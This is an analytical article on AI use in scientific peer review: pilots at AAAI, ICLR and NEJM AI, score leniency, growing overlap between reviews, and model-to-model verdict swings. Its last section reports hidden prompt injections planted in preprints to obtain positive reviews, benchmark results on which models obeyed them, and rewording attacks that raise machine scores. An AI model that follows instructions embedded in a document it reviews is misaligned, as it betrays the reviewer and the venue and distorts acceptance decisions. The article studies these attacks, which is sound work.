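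Committee members saw the machine reviews as a supplement. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the machine review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. That could mean the committee kept its independence, or that the machine reviews seldom raised anything decisive. In the written comments, the most frequent complaint about the pilot was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Others complained that the length of the reviews made more work for everyone who had to read them.

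Every paper in the AAAI pilot received a machine review, so the pilot can't show whether those reviews changed any decisions. AAAI could have tested this by withholding the machine reviews from a random tenth of the papers.

### Comments on the reviewer's draft

ICLR had tried a more cautious design a year earlier. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial in which a model commented on the human reviews instead of reviewing the papers. The model looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Its comments appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a report. Only that reviewer and the program chairs could see them, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

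Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews for feedback in one group, half in another and all in the third, for a total of 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. The system classified 2,692 of these as needing no comment and failed to produce acceptable feedback for another 829, so 18,946 reviews received comments. Only the number selected exceeded 20,000, although descriptions of the trial often say that more than 20,000 reviews received feedback.

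Each review passed through Claude Sonnet 3.5 several times:

1. Two separate runs read the paper and the review, and each listed possible comments.
2. A third run merged the lists.
3. A fourth removed comments that were inaccurate, unclear or petty.
4. A fifth put the rest into a standard format.

The system then tested whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and if it failed a second time, the reviewer received nothing. This took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

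None of these four tests checks whether a comment is true. The researchers dealt with accuracy by requiring the model to be certain, and to quote the paper, before suggesting that a reviewer had misunderstood something. The model therefore rarely did so, and most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. The trial provides good evidence about vague reviews but little about whether a model can get reviewers to correct false statements, which do more harm than vague ones.

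Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reports, compared with 9.4% of the control group. If 9.4% would have revised anyway, the feedback prompted about 3,250 of the 5,031 revisions. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Across all reviewers selected for feedback, including those who changed nothing, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group.

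Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, whereas reviewers overall adopted fewer than one in five. The comparison suggests that following the advice usually improves a review, though the researchers may have partly preferred the revised reviews for their length. Evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 rated longer reviews higher even when the extra text was padding.

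Some of the published examples are less reassuring than the averages. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to contribute new ideas. But when one reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method only on image classification, the model suggested two questions for the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The authors had no way of knowing that a model had written them. ICML's permissive policy for 2026 prohibits reviewers from asking a chatbot for such questions.

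Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper already contained results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The revision removed a mistake from the review but left the authors with a request for a new experiment.

Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible, although longer replies are also more work. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the rest. The margin of error for groups of this size is about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the difference.

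For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers about their experience with the tool. According to Kim and colleagues, the reviewers saw gains in efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

### A journal decision within seven days

*NEJM AI*, a medical journal from the publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, gives models a much larger role in some of its decisions. Its editor-in-chief, Kohane, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will review better than most current reviewers. According to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2025), the journal's Fast Track process, which it described in a November 2025 editorial, aims to review selected papers within seven days.

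Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, write that the editors consider one opinion each from an associate editor, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5. By their account, the models replace outside reviewers, whereas AAAI's machine review supplemented human reviews.

Machine reviews appeal to journals because human reviewers can be hard to find. Zimmer and Bousquet, the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, write that journals frequently contact 30 or 40 people to secure two reviewers. That is probably true of hard cases rather than the average, since their own journal approached a little over 2,000 people in 2024 for about 500 submissions. Even so, skipping the search could save authors weeks.

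The quality of the decisions is harder to judge because the journal chooses which papers to fast-track. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial of note-taking software with 238 doctors, was apparently among the first. Clinical trials may suit machine reviewers unusually well, so success with them would not show that the process works for papers with unfamiliar methods. Zimmer and Bousquet worry that models trained on past research will favour dominant topics, undervalue negative results and fail to recognize breakthroughs. Using models from two companies gives only limited protection against these problems, since different models' criticisms overlap much more than different people's.

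The journal published its prompts and the models' responses in an appendix to the editorial, so outsiders can compare the criticisms with the papers. AAAI described the purpose of each prompt but withheld the exact wording because authors might tailor papers to it or hide instructions aimed at it. That concern is reasonable for a system AAAI may use again on thousands of papers, but withholding the wording makes the system harder for outsiders to check.

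### Private feedback before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives comments only to authors, before any reviewer sees the paper. Google first tried it at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a computer science conference, and then at ICML and NeurIPS. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announced it for ICLR 2027. For one week in September 2026, each author could submit one paper by ticking a box on the submission form, and the tool would review each paper only once. Reviewers and chairs had no access to the results.

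The tool uses Google's Gemini models to comment on proofs, experiments and writing. At STOC, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report on about 4,500 papers and 869 survey responses:

| Response at ICML 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback mostly or very helpful | 73.3% |
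| Said it improved the paper's clarity | 87.3% |
| Found significant gaps in their theory that took over an hour to fix (authors of theory papers) | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of it (authors of experimental papers) | 31% |

Google researchers and the conference's program chairs wrote this account, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer the survey. The figure for gaps in theory is still impressive, because authors are unlikely to spend an hour repairing a proof out of politeness. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these gaps a colleague or an ordinary chatbot would have found. The survey also didn't measure whether the papers did better in review. Jayaram and colleagues expect such feedback to ease the burden on reviewers, but it would do so only if better-prepared papers took less time to review or authors held back papers with serious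 flaws.

False alarms do less damage here than in an official review. Andreas and colleagues warn that the model may flag correct statements and miss real errors, and they leave authors to verify its output. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss a bad objection without persuading anyone else. Under King and Worthington's scheme, by contrast, authors would have to explain their disagreements to the journal.

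### Who sees the output and who answers for it

| Design | Who sees the model's text | Who decides what to do with it | Whether authors must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Chairs | Optional, and only in the second phase |
| ICLR 2025 | The reviewer and the program chairs | The reviewer | Only to points in the reviewer's final report |
| *NEJM AI* | Editors, and readers of the published appendix | Editors | Presumably to any point the editors pass on |
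| Paper Assistant Tool | Authors | Authors | No |

AAAI labeled its machine reviews, so everyone knew that a model had written them. In the ICLR trial, the reviewer knew that the feedback came from a model, but the authors received an ordinary review with no sign of which sentences the model had suggested. ICLR did, however, have both the original and the revised report, and it now requires both from reviewers who use their own chatbots.

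The venues also secured better protection for manuscripts than reviewers usually get with a personal chatbot account. Under AAAI's agreement with OpenAI, the company did not log the papers or reviews and held them only in temporary memory. Google promises not to train on papers submitted to PAT and to delete them within seven days of the programme's end. Its staff may open a paper only to fix a technical problem, and only with the author's approval. In the ICLR trial, the researchers gave the model no identifying information about authors or reviewers. Only PAT leaves the upload to the author, which addresses the complaint that reviewers send manuscripts to companies the authors did not choose.

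The United Nations University's guidance *From Months to Days* states that editors remain responsible for the AI-assisted decisions they authorize. This is easiest to apply in a design like ICLR's, where the reviewer who decides whether to accept a suggestion has just read the paper and will submit the report. At AAAI, no person had vouched for the individual criticisms before the chairs read them, and a chair with many papers has little time to check each criticism. *NEJM AI* has a responsible editor, but as Zimmer and Bousquet describe the process, that editor has no outside specialist to ask when the models produce a doubtful objection.

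UNU also calls for a meaningful way to appeal. AAAI let authors reply in the second phase but did not require them to answer the machine review. In practice, few would risk ignoring a criticism that the chairs could read. Heng Li's objection to long machine-written lists therefore applies to AAAI's reviews too, particularly as respondents found the reviews too long and too focused on minor issues.

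## Effects on scores, decisions and the variety of criticism

Conferences combine thousands of reviews. If the machine-assisted ones are all slightly more favorable, or tend to raise the same objections, decisions can change even though an editor may find nothing wrong with any single review.

### Kinder scores at ICLR 2024

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, looked for such an effect in the 28,028 reviews of ICLR 2024. They ran GPTZero on each review and labelled it AI-assisted if the detector gave it less than a 50% probability of being entirely human-written. GPTZero had flagged 1.7% of reviews written before ChatGPT, so they subtracted that share and estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

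The researchers compared reviews of the same paper, because reviewers may use a model more often for some kinds of paper, which would make a comparison of average scores across all assisted and human reviews misleading. They used 3,357 papers that had at least one assisted review and two human ones. Scores in assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the scores in an assisted and a human review differed, the assisted review's score was higher in an estimated 53.4% of cases.

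To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers matched each of 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a paper with the same number of reviews, all written by humans. All but one of the scores had to be identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an assisted score of 8 could be matched to a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. The researchers chose the possible match with the most similar abstract and reviews. ICLR accepted the papers with an assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than their matches. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6.

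An extra 3.1% of 2,580 papers is about 80. If ICLR accepts a roughly fixed share of submissions, about 80 other papers were rejected as a result.

The matching controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model might score more generously even without it, perhaps because they know the subject less well or have read the paper less closely. Russo Latona and colleagues present their estimates as causal, but that is justified only if these reviewers would have scored like other reviewers had they not used a model.

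### Leniency towards weak papers

A related worry is that models favour text written by models, which would reward authors for letting a model write their papers. Sharma and colleagues at first seemed to find this bias at ICLR 2024 and 2025. After they adjusted for subject area, assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and machine-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points.

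That comparison still mixed different papers. Among only the 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, the two gaps were 0.24 and 0.34 points. The extra leniency, which is the difference between them, fell to 0.10 points and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

To find out why it shrank, they set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. When that review gave a 3 or less, assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones, but for good papers there was almost no gap. Machine-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. Assisted reviewers were apparently lenient towards weak papers in general, and machine-assisted papers gained more from this because a larger share of them were weak. The comparison by quality included only 333 machine-assisted papers,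 so it could easily have missed a modest preference for them.

The researchers also had GPT-4o review papers on its own, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality. Human reviewers who used models gave scores that matched quality much more closely, so they were probably correcting the model's scores or using the model only to write the text.

Up to 49% of area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025 were substantially machine-written, according to the same word-frequency method. At equal review scores, papers with such summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. The chairs were not simply following the model, since GPT-4o accepted 19.1% of 230 papers when it decided from the reviews alone, while the chairs had accepted 46.5% of them. The higher odds may arise because chairs use a model for the easier task of summarizing an acceptance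 and write the rejections themselves.

### Reviewers who raise the same problems

Reviewers can also lose their independence without any change in the average score. Gusev measured this by critique overlap, which is the number of problems that two reviews of a paper share, divided by the number of problems in the review that lists fewer.

Suppose reviewer A lists five problems, B lists eight and C lists six. A and B share one problem, B and C share two, and A and C share none. As a share of the shorter list in each pair, the overlaps are 1/5, 2/6 and 0, or about 18% on average. Together, A and B raise 12 different problems, and C adds four new ones.

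Gusev had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, list the criticisms in each review and group those that the authors could answer with a single fix. Two complaints about different missing comparisons would count as two problems. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, both based on reviews collected during the discussion phase. It was between 8.9% and 10.8% from 2020 to 2025, but those figures come from final reviews.

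In 2026, a third review contributed 6.12 problems that the other two had not raised. In 2027 it contributed 5.46, even though reviews contained slightly more criticisms than before. The share of the third reviewer's criticisms that were new fell from 85% to about 75%. Authors and chairs still gain a good deal from a third reader, but less than they did a year earlier.

A model did both the listing and the grouping, so its biases could have affected the result. Its lists captured nearly all the criticisms that people had marked in two earlier collections, but there was no human-labelled data to check the grouping against. When Gusev repeated the procedure with three other models on a sample, the level of overlap varied, but the increase from 2026 to 2027 was always between 7 and 10 points. Luna's grouping showed almost no overlap between reviews of different papers in either year, so it wasn't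 merging unrelated complaints.

### How much of the increase comes from machine text

Gusev used the detector MELD to divide pairs of ICLR reviews by how many of the two it flagged:

| Reviews flagged in the pair | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |
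| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 12.0% | 21.3% |

Papers with an obvious flaw may attract both more repetition and more hurried reviewers, so it is fairer to compare pairs of reviews of the same paper. Within the same paper, two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones by 3.0 points at ICLR 2024 and 2025, by 4.5 points at ICLR 2026 and 2027, and by 5.4 points across five journal sources, including the PLOS journals and F1000.

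The model that groups criticisms might match two of them because their wording is similar. To test this, Gusev had Luna rewrite two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from before ChatGPT. Polishing the reviews raised their overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline of their content raised it by 0.9 points. Style can therefore explain only part of the gap.

Alternatively, MELD may tend to flag reviewers who make common criticisms, whether or not they use a model. If so, the reviews with the highest MELD scores should also have overlapped more before ChatGPT. Gusev took the top 45% from each pre-ChatGPT year and found gaps of −3.3 points for 2020, −1.2 for 2021 and 2022, and 0.2 for 2023. Reviews that GigaCheck flagged also overlapped more with one another at every conference.

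These checks make it likely that machine-assisted reviews repeat one another more, but the growth in their share explains little of the 2027 increase in overlap. If overlap within each row of the table had stayed at its 2026 level, the larger share of flagged pairs would have raised the total only from 12.0% to about 12.6%. The rest of the increase came from more overlap within each kind of pair. Among flagged reviews, that could mean that reviewers had moved from using models to polish their text to asking them for criticisms, or that newer models produce more similar criticisms.

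The increase among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%, is harder to explain. MELD misses most polished reviews, but they probably don't account for the increase because polishing barely affects overlap. Gusev speculates that some reviewers are rewriting a model's criticisms in their own words, which MELD would also miss. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have led more reviewers to focus on the same main problems. Gusev tested the effect of an earlier form but not of this wording. The new form probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since overlap also rose at F1000 and PLOS, though by less.

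Comparing whole reviews, as Baumann and colleagues did, would not have revealed the change. Gusev used a similar measure and found that reviews of the same ICLR paper were hardly more alike in 2027 than in 2026.

A single review can also become narrower. Gusev, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Organization Science* that machine-written reviews at one management journal covered a narrower range of topics. Two narrow reviews could concentrate on different topics, but they are more likely to overlap if the same model chose the topics for both.

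### More criticism of the appendix

The subjects of criticism have also changed. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms in ICLR reviews in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, while requests for more statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%.

Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found a similar shift in where reviewers look. Machine-learning papers have a main text of limited length, followed by appendices that can run to dozens of pages. They asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review papers with long appendices, then had the same model identify the sections each weakness drew on. For ICLR 2027 papers, 62.0% of the weaknesses drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

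Most of that 62.0% also involved the main text, and only 14.2% of the weaknesses the models identified came from the appendix alone. In one case, a model found that an equation in the main text gave a term a variable weight while two appendices reported a weight of 1.0. This was a useful catch that few human reviewers would have made. Human reviewers, however, often criticized the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters, and the models rarely did. If every reviewer relies on such a model, authors may receive excellent checks of their details without anyone questioning the idea itself.

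Reviews submitted to ICLR have moved in the same direction. The share of weaknesses that drew on the appendix rose from 6.1% for the 2025 conference to 11.3% for 2026 and 27.6% for 2027. If people still drew on the appendix for 8.4% of their criticisms and models for 62.0%, the 2027 share would mean that about 36% of that year's criticisms came from models. This estimate is rough because it comes from one review each of 200 papers, and authors' and reviewers' habits may have changed for other reasons. Ghosh and colleagues call the increase a correlation in time, not proof that models caused it. They did not check whether the criticisms were correct.

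### Verdicts that change with the model

Human reviewers differ in harshness, but a new version of a model can make everyone who uses it harsher at the same time. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review ICLR 2027 submissions with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recommended accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5, released in September, recommended accepting 10%. The recommendation changed from accept to reject for 95 papers and from reject to accept for none. Two Gemini models differed by about as much, recommending acceptance for 68% and 15% of 60 papers.

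Guo tried to correct this by telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Much of the change came from the criticisms themselves. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate what was left. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended acceptance 35 percentage points less often when given the newer version's criticisms. After a neutral rewrite, the newer reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 83% of the newer version's points as supported by the paper, compared with 87% of the older version's. The newer version's reviews were therefore harsher mostly because they listed more faults.

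The rankings changed much less than the verdicts. On 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper stood among all submissions correlated at 0.73. If each version had picked its top 30%, the two would have agreed on about 12 of 17 papers. Opus 5.5's ranking matched the average of two human reviewers somewhat better than a third human's score did (0.44 against 0.23 on 99 papers), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A conference that used a model to assess papers would do better to ask for a ranking than a score. Guo has registered tests of whether the rankings predict ICLR's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

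These results also limit how far the older studies apply to reviewing now, because the leniency at ICLR 2024 and 2025 came from reviewers using models of that time. In Guo's main sample, human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, while Opus 4.6 did so for 82% of the papers and Opus 5.5 for 12%. Reviewers who adopted Opus 5.5's verdicts would have lowered scores.

Scores change much less when the same model is run again. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a study in which Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The study is apparently *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, which Guo cites. Voss's headline has the figure backwards, since 56.5% is the share of papers to which the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. This is a strict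 test, because about 44% of papers would fail it even if each run had only a 5.6% chance of departing from the paper's usual score. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

Some models' scores vary more when they review the same paper repeatedly. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also used ten reviews per paper and found that scores typically varied by about 0.5 points for four models, including GPT-5.5, but by 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), two scores that the same language model gave a paper differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average.

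Voss treats any change in score as a failure, a stricter standard than human reviewers are held to. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper correlate at only about 0.29 in the model by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei. Consistency also has a drawback when several reviewers consult the same language model, because the more consistent its opinions are, the less the second and third add to the first.

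### Comparing these results with the ICML experiment

The ICML experiment found almost no difference in scores or decisions between reviewers who could use models and those who could not. This is compatible with the findings from ICLR, where the effects were small enough for the ICML experiment to miss. Gaps of 0.14 and 0.24 points on ICLR's ten-point scale correspond to about 0.08 and 0.14 on ICML's six-point scale. If the same gaps applied at ICML, the ban would have lowered the average score by between 0.01 and 0.09 points, depending on the size of the gap and whether the ban stopped 13 or 69 reviewers in 100 from using a model. The experiment's margin of error was about 0.07 points.

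The experiment has one large advantage: Kim and colleagues assigned some of the reviewers to the policies at random, so kinder reviewers could not sort themselves into the permissive group, as they could at ICLR. The near-zero result therefore fits the view that part of the ICLR gap reflects who uses models rather than what the models do. It fits equally well with the possibility that the models of 2026 were no longer lenient.

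Sharma and colleagues had warned that ICML's permissive policy could let in more weak, machine-assisted papers. The similar acceptance rates show no sign of this, though they can't rule it out.

The experiment provides even less evidence about the variety of criticism. If three reviewers make the same criticisms, the authors learn of fewer problems, but the average score and acceptance rate can stay the same.

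Overlap among reviews of accepted ICML papers rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026. ICML changed both its review form and its rules on language models between those years. The public reviews don't show which language model policy each reviewer was under, but the organizers have that information and could compare overlap between the groups randomly assigned to each policy.

A ban on model use that many reviewers ignore would probably do little to restore variety, even if models are the reason it has declined. At ICML, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.0 points more than two unflagged ones. If model use caused that whole gap, and the ban reduced the share of machine-assisted reviews by 13 percentage points, overlap would fall by only about half a point (0.13 × 4.0).

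## Manuscripts written to influence machine reviewers

Once reviewers or conferences use language models to judge papers, authors have a reason to write for the models. Some have put hidden instructions to a model in their manuscripts. Others could raise their scores by rewording the paper, which breaks no rule.

### Why a model may obey a manuscript

When a reviewer uploads a paper and asks for an assessment, the model receives the request and the manuscript as one run of text. Developers train models to carry out requests and to put the user's request ahead of anything in an attached document. But models learn this priority from examples, and no fixed barrier in the software stops them from treating the manuscript's text as instructions. A sentence in the manuscript phrased as a request can therefore change the review. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the hidden-phrase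 watermark that ICML used against its reviewers relies on the same weakness.

A human reviewer who noticed a sentence pleading for a good review would probably hold it against the paper. Authors don't know who will review their paper, so they can't test a draft on those people first. But they can run a commercial model on the draft as often as they like, and wording that sways the model may well work on every reviewer who consults it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) points to a precedent in finance, where companies revise their disclosures once they know that machines read them.

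An author who writes for a machine reviewer has a good chance of getting one. Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully machine-written. If those reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance (1 − 0.79⁴) of receiving at least one of them.

### Hidden instructions in preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. According to iAfrica, there were 17 preprints, mostly in computer science, and the institutions included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Ten days later, *Nature* reported that it had independently found 18 such preprints. All 18 were in computer science, and their authors claimed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are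 Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The two lists may overlap, and both counts are minimums because searches find only the wording people think to look for.

A Waseda professor defended hiding prompts in manuscripts as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, calls it research misconduct. Lin describes one author who planned to withdraw a paper and another who defended the hidden prompt as a test of whether reviewers followed the rules. In The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found it understandable that authors would respond this way to reviewers who might be breaking the rules themselves.

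The defence would be convincing if the instructions had been to produce a harmless mark, like ICML's watermark. An instruction to praise the paper exposes a reviewer only if the author reports the review, and an author has little reason to report a glowing review.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, ICML's 2025 organizers called it misconduct to hide a prompt meant to obtain a favourable review, but allowed prompts meant to detect a reviewer's use of a model. They rejected the excuse that reviewers were forbidden to use models anyway, comparing the hidden prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. For 2026, ICLR treated a hidden prompt that produces a positive machine review as collusion, and its chairs held the author responsible for asking and the reviewer for submitting the result. ICML listed prompt injection among the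 abuses that can lead to the rejection of an author's other submissions too.

The practice has since appeared outside computer science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found a hidden instruction in a figure of a biomechanics preprint by searching the file for a single word. Taylor & Francis, which had published the paper in a journal, retracted it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed inserting the text. Brown didn't find the instruction in the journal's version, so a publisher that searched only its finished articles would have missed it.

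### How far one hidden instruction moves a review

When the preprints came to light, *Nature* noted that nobody knew how often machine reviewers followed such instructions. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, have since tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper as submitted and again with one hidden instruction to be positive. The researchers then looked at the papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, since these had the most room to rise. The table shows the results for five of the models on the ICLR 2025 papers. The last three columns give shares of the papers counted in the first column.

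| Model | Scored below 8 without the instruction | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more | Fewer negative cues in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.4% | 29.4% | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 34.3% |

The instruction raised 62.6% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had scored below 8 to at least that level. But the model had already given 87% of the papers an 8 or more without any instruction, so those it raised were only about 8% of the total (0.133 × 0.626). A model this lenient would be a poor reviewer even if every author were honest. GPT-5.4 was much stricter, and the instruction almost never raised a paper's score to an 8.

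Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that hidden instructions also soften the written criticism, even when the score does not change. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the instructions affect the ratings given by susceptible models. GPT-5.4's reviews had fewer negative cues for 34.3% of papers, but there is no baseline for how often the count would fall if the added sentence were irrelevant. If the count were equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same, it would fall a third of the time.

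Resistance also depended on the papers being reviewed and the wording of the instruction. The instruction raised GPT-4o mini's scores for 96.4% of the low-scoring NeurIPS 2022 papers, compared with 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, some wordings had little effect while one controlled nearly every outcome. GPT-5.4's good result therefore shows only that it resisted one particular instruction, and a determined author would try others. The newest model in the benchmark dates from May 2026, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the models that reviewers were using by the autumn.

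### Rewording that raises scores

Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. Ananya (2026) reported on this problem in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The article appears to be based on the paper-laundering experiment by Baumann and colleagues, in which one automatic rewrite raised machine scores by an average of 0.45 points. GPT-5.4's rewrites were the most effective whichever model did the reviewing, and scores tended to rise more with GPT reviewers than with Claude.

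Changing only the abstract can be enough to influence a machine reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues took 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, and had a model produce new versions of each abstract. They kept the version a machine reviewer scored highest and repeated this for five rounds, which cost about $1 and took five minutes per paper. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text, and the rest stayed the same.

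The study tested three approaches: rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, rewriting it from a summary of the paper, and making bolder claims. Taking the best result for each paper, about 38% of papers had a statistically significant increase in score. Chance alone would produce no more than about 15%, since each of the three tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. Among the papers that improved, scores rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.3 to 0.5 points, close to what Baumann and colleagues found.

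Papers that the model had clearly rejected were the easiest to improve, with a success rate above 50%, compared with under 30% for borderline ones. The models also raised their ratings of soundness and contribution more than their ratings of presentation, although only the presentation had changed.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, which are longer, so the abstract is a smaller share of the text. Scores rose significantly for four of them with Gemini as the reviewer and for one with GPT-5.4 mini. Li, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that journals are vulnerable too, but chance would produce the GPT-5.4 mini result.

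In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a model revise the presentation of more than 500 recent preprints. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but had to leave the data, figures, equations and results unchanged. After each round, the model used new machine reviews of the paper to plan its next changes. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

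They also compared their method with simpler ones on a subset of the papers:

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewer | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with no aim of gaming the reviewer | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Repeated revision designed to raise the score | 1.53 | 1.02 |

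The third row matters most for policy. An AI system that only kept revising the paper achieved more than half the score gain of one built to exploit the reviewer. Authors would do much the same under King and Worthington's scheme, so scores could rise for all papers without anyone intending to cheat.

Changing how a paper described its place in earlier research helped more than polishing its sentences. One paper reported tests on two datasets, which the machine-generated review listed as too few for a leading conference. After a revision presented the same two datasets as complementary, the new review listed them as a strength, and the paper's score went from 3 to 6.

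The models' assessments of a paper's strengths improved in 86.1% of the rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 31.6%. Scores levelled off at about 5 to 5.5 for papers that lacked important experiments, so presentation could not fully make up for missing evidence. Papers with invented evidence may get past this limit. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study called BadScientist, in which models gave favourable reviews to generated papers that reported no real experiments.

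### How people are influenced

Human reviewers can also be influenced. They favour famous authors when they can see the names, and Baumann and colleagues mention collusion rings, in which researchers agree to support one another's papers. Collusion and bribery depend on a partner who may refuse or report the offer, whereas a hidden instruction can work through a reviewer who does not know it is there.

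Rewording is harder to condemn, because authors have always tried to present their work well. A good explanation of why two datasets are enough might also persuade a human reviewer, perhaps rightly. Li, Zhang and colleagues define a harmless rewording as one that would barely change human experts' verdict, but they assume that their new abstracts meet this definition. No human reviewers assessed the original and reworded papers in these experiments, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to machine reviewers. A conference could test this by randomly assigning human reviewers to one version or the other.

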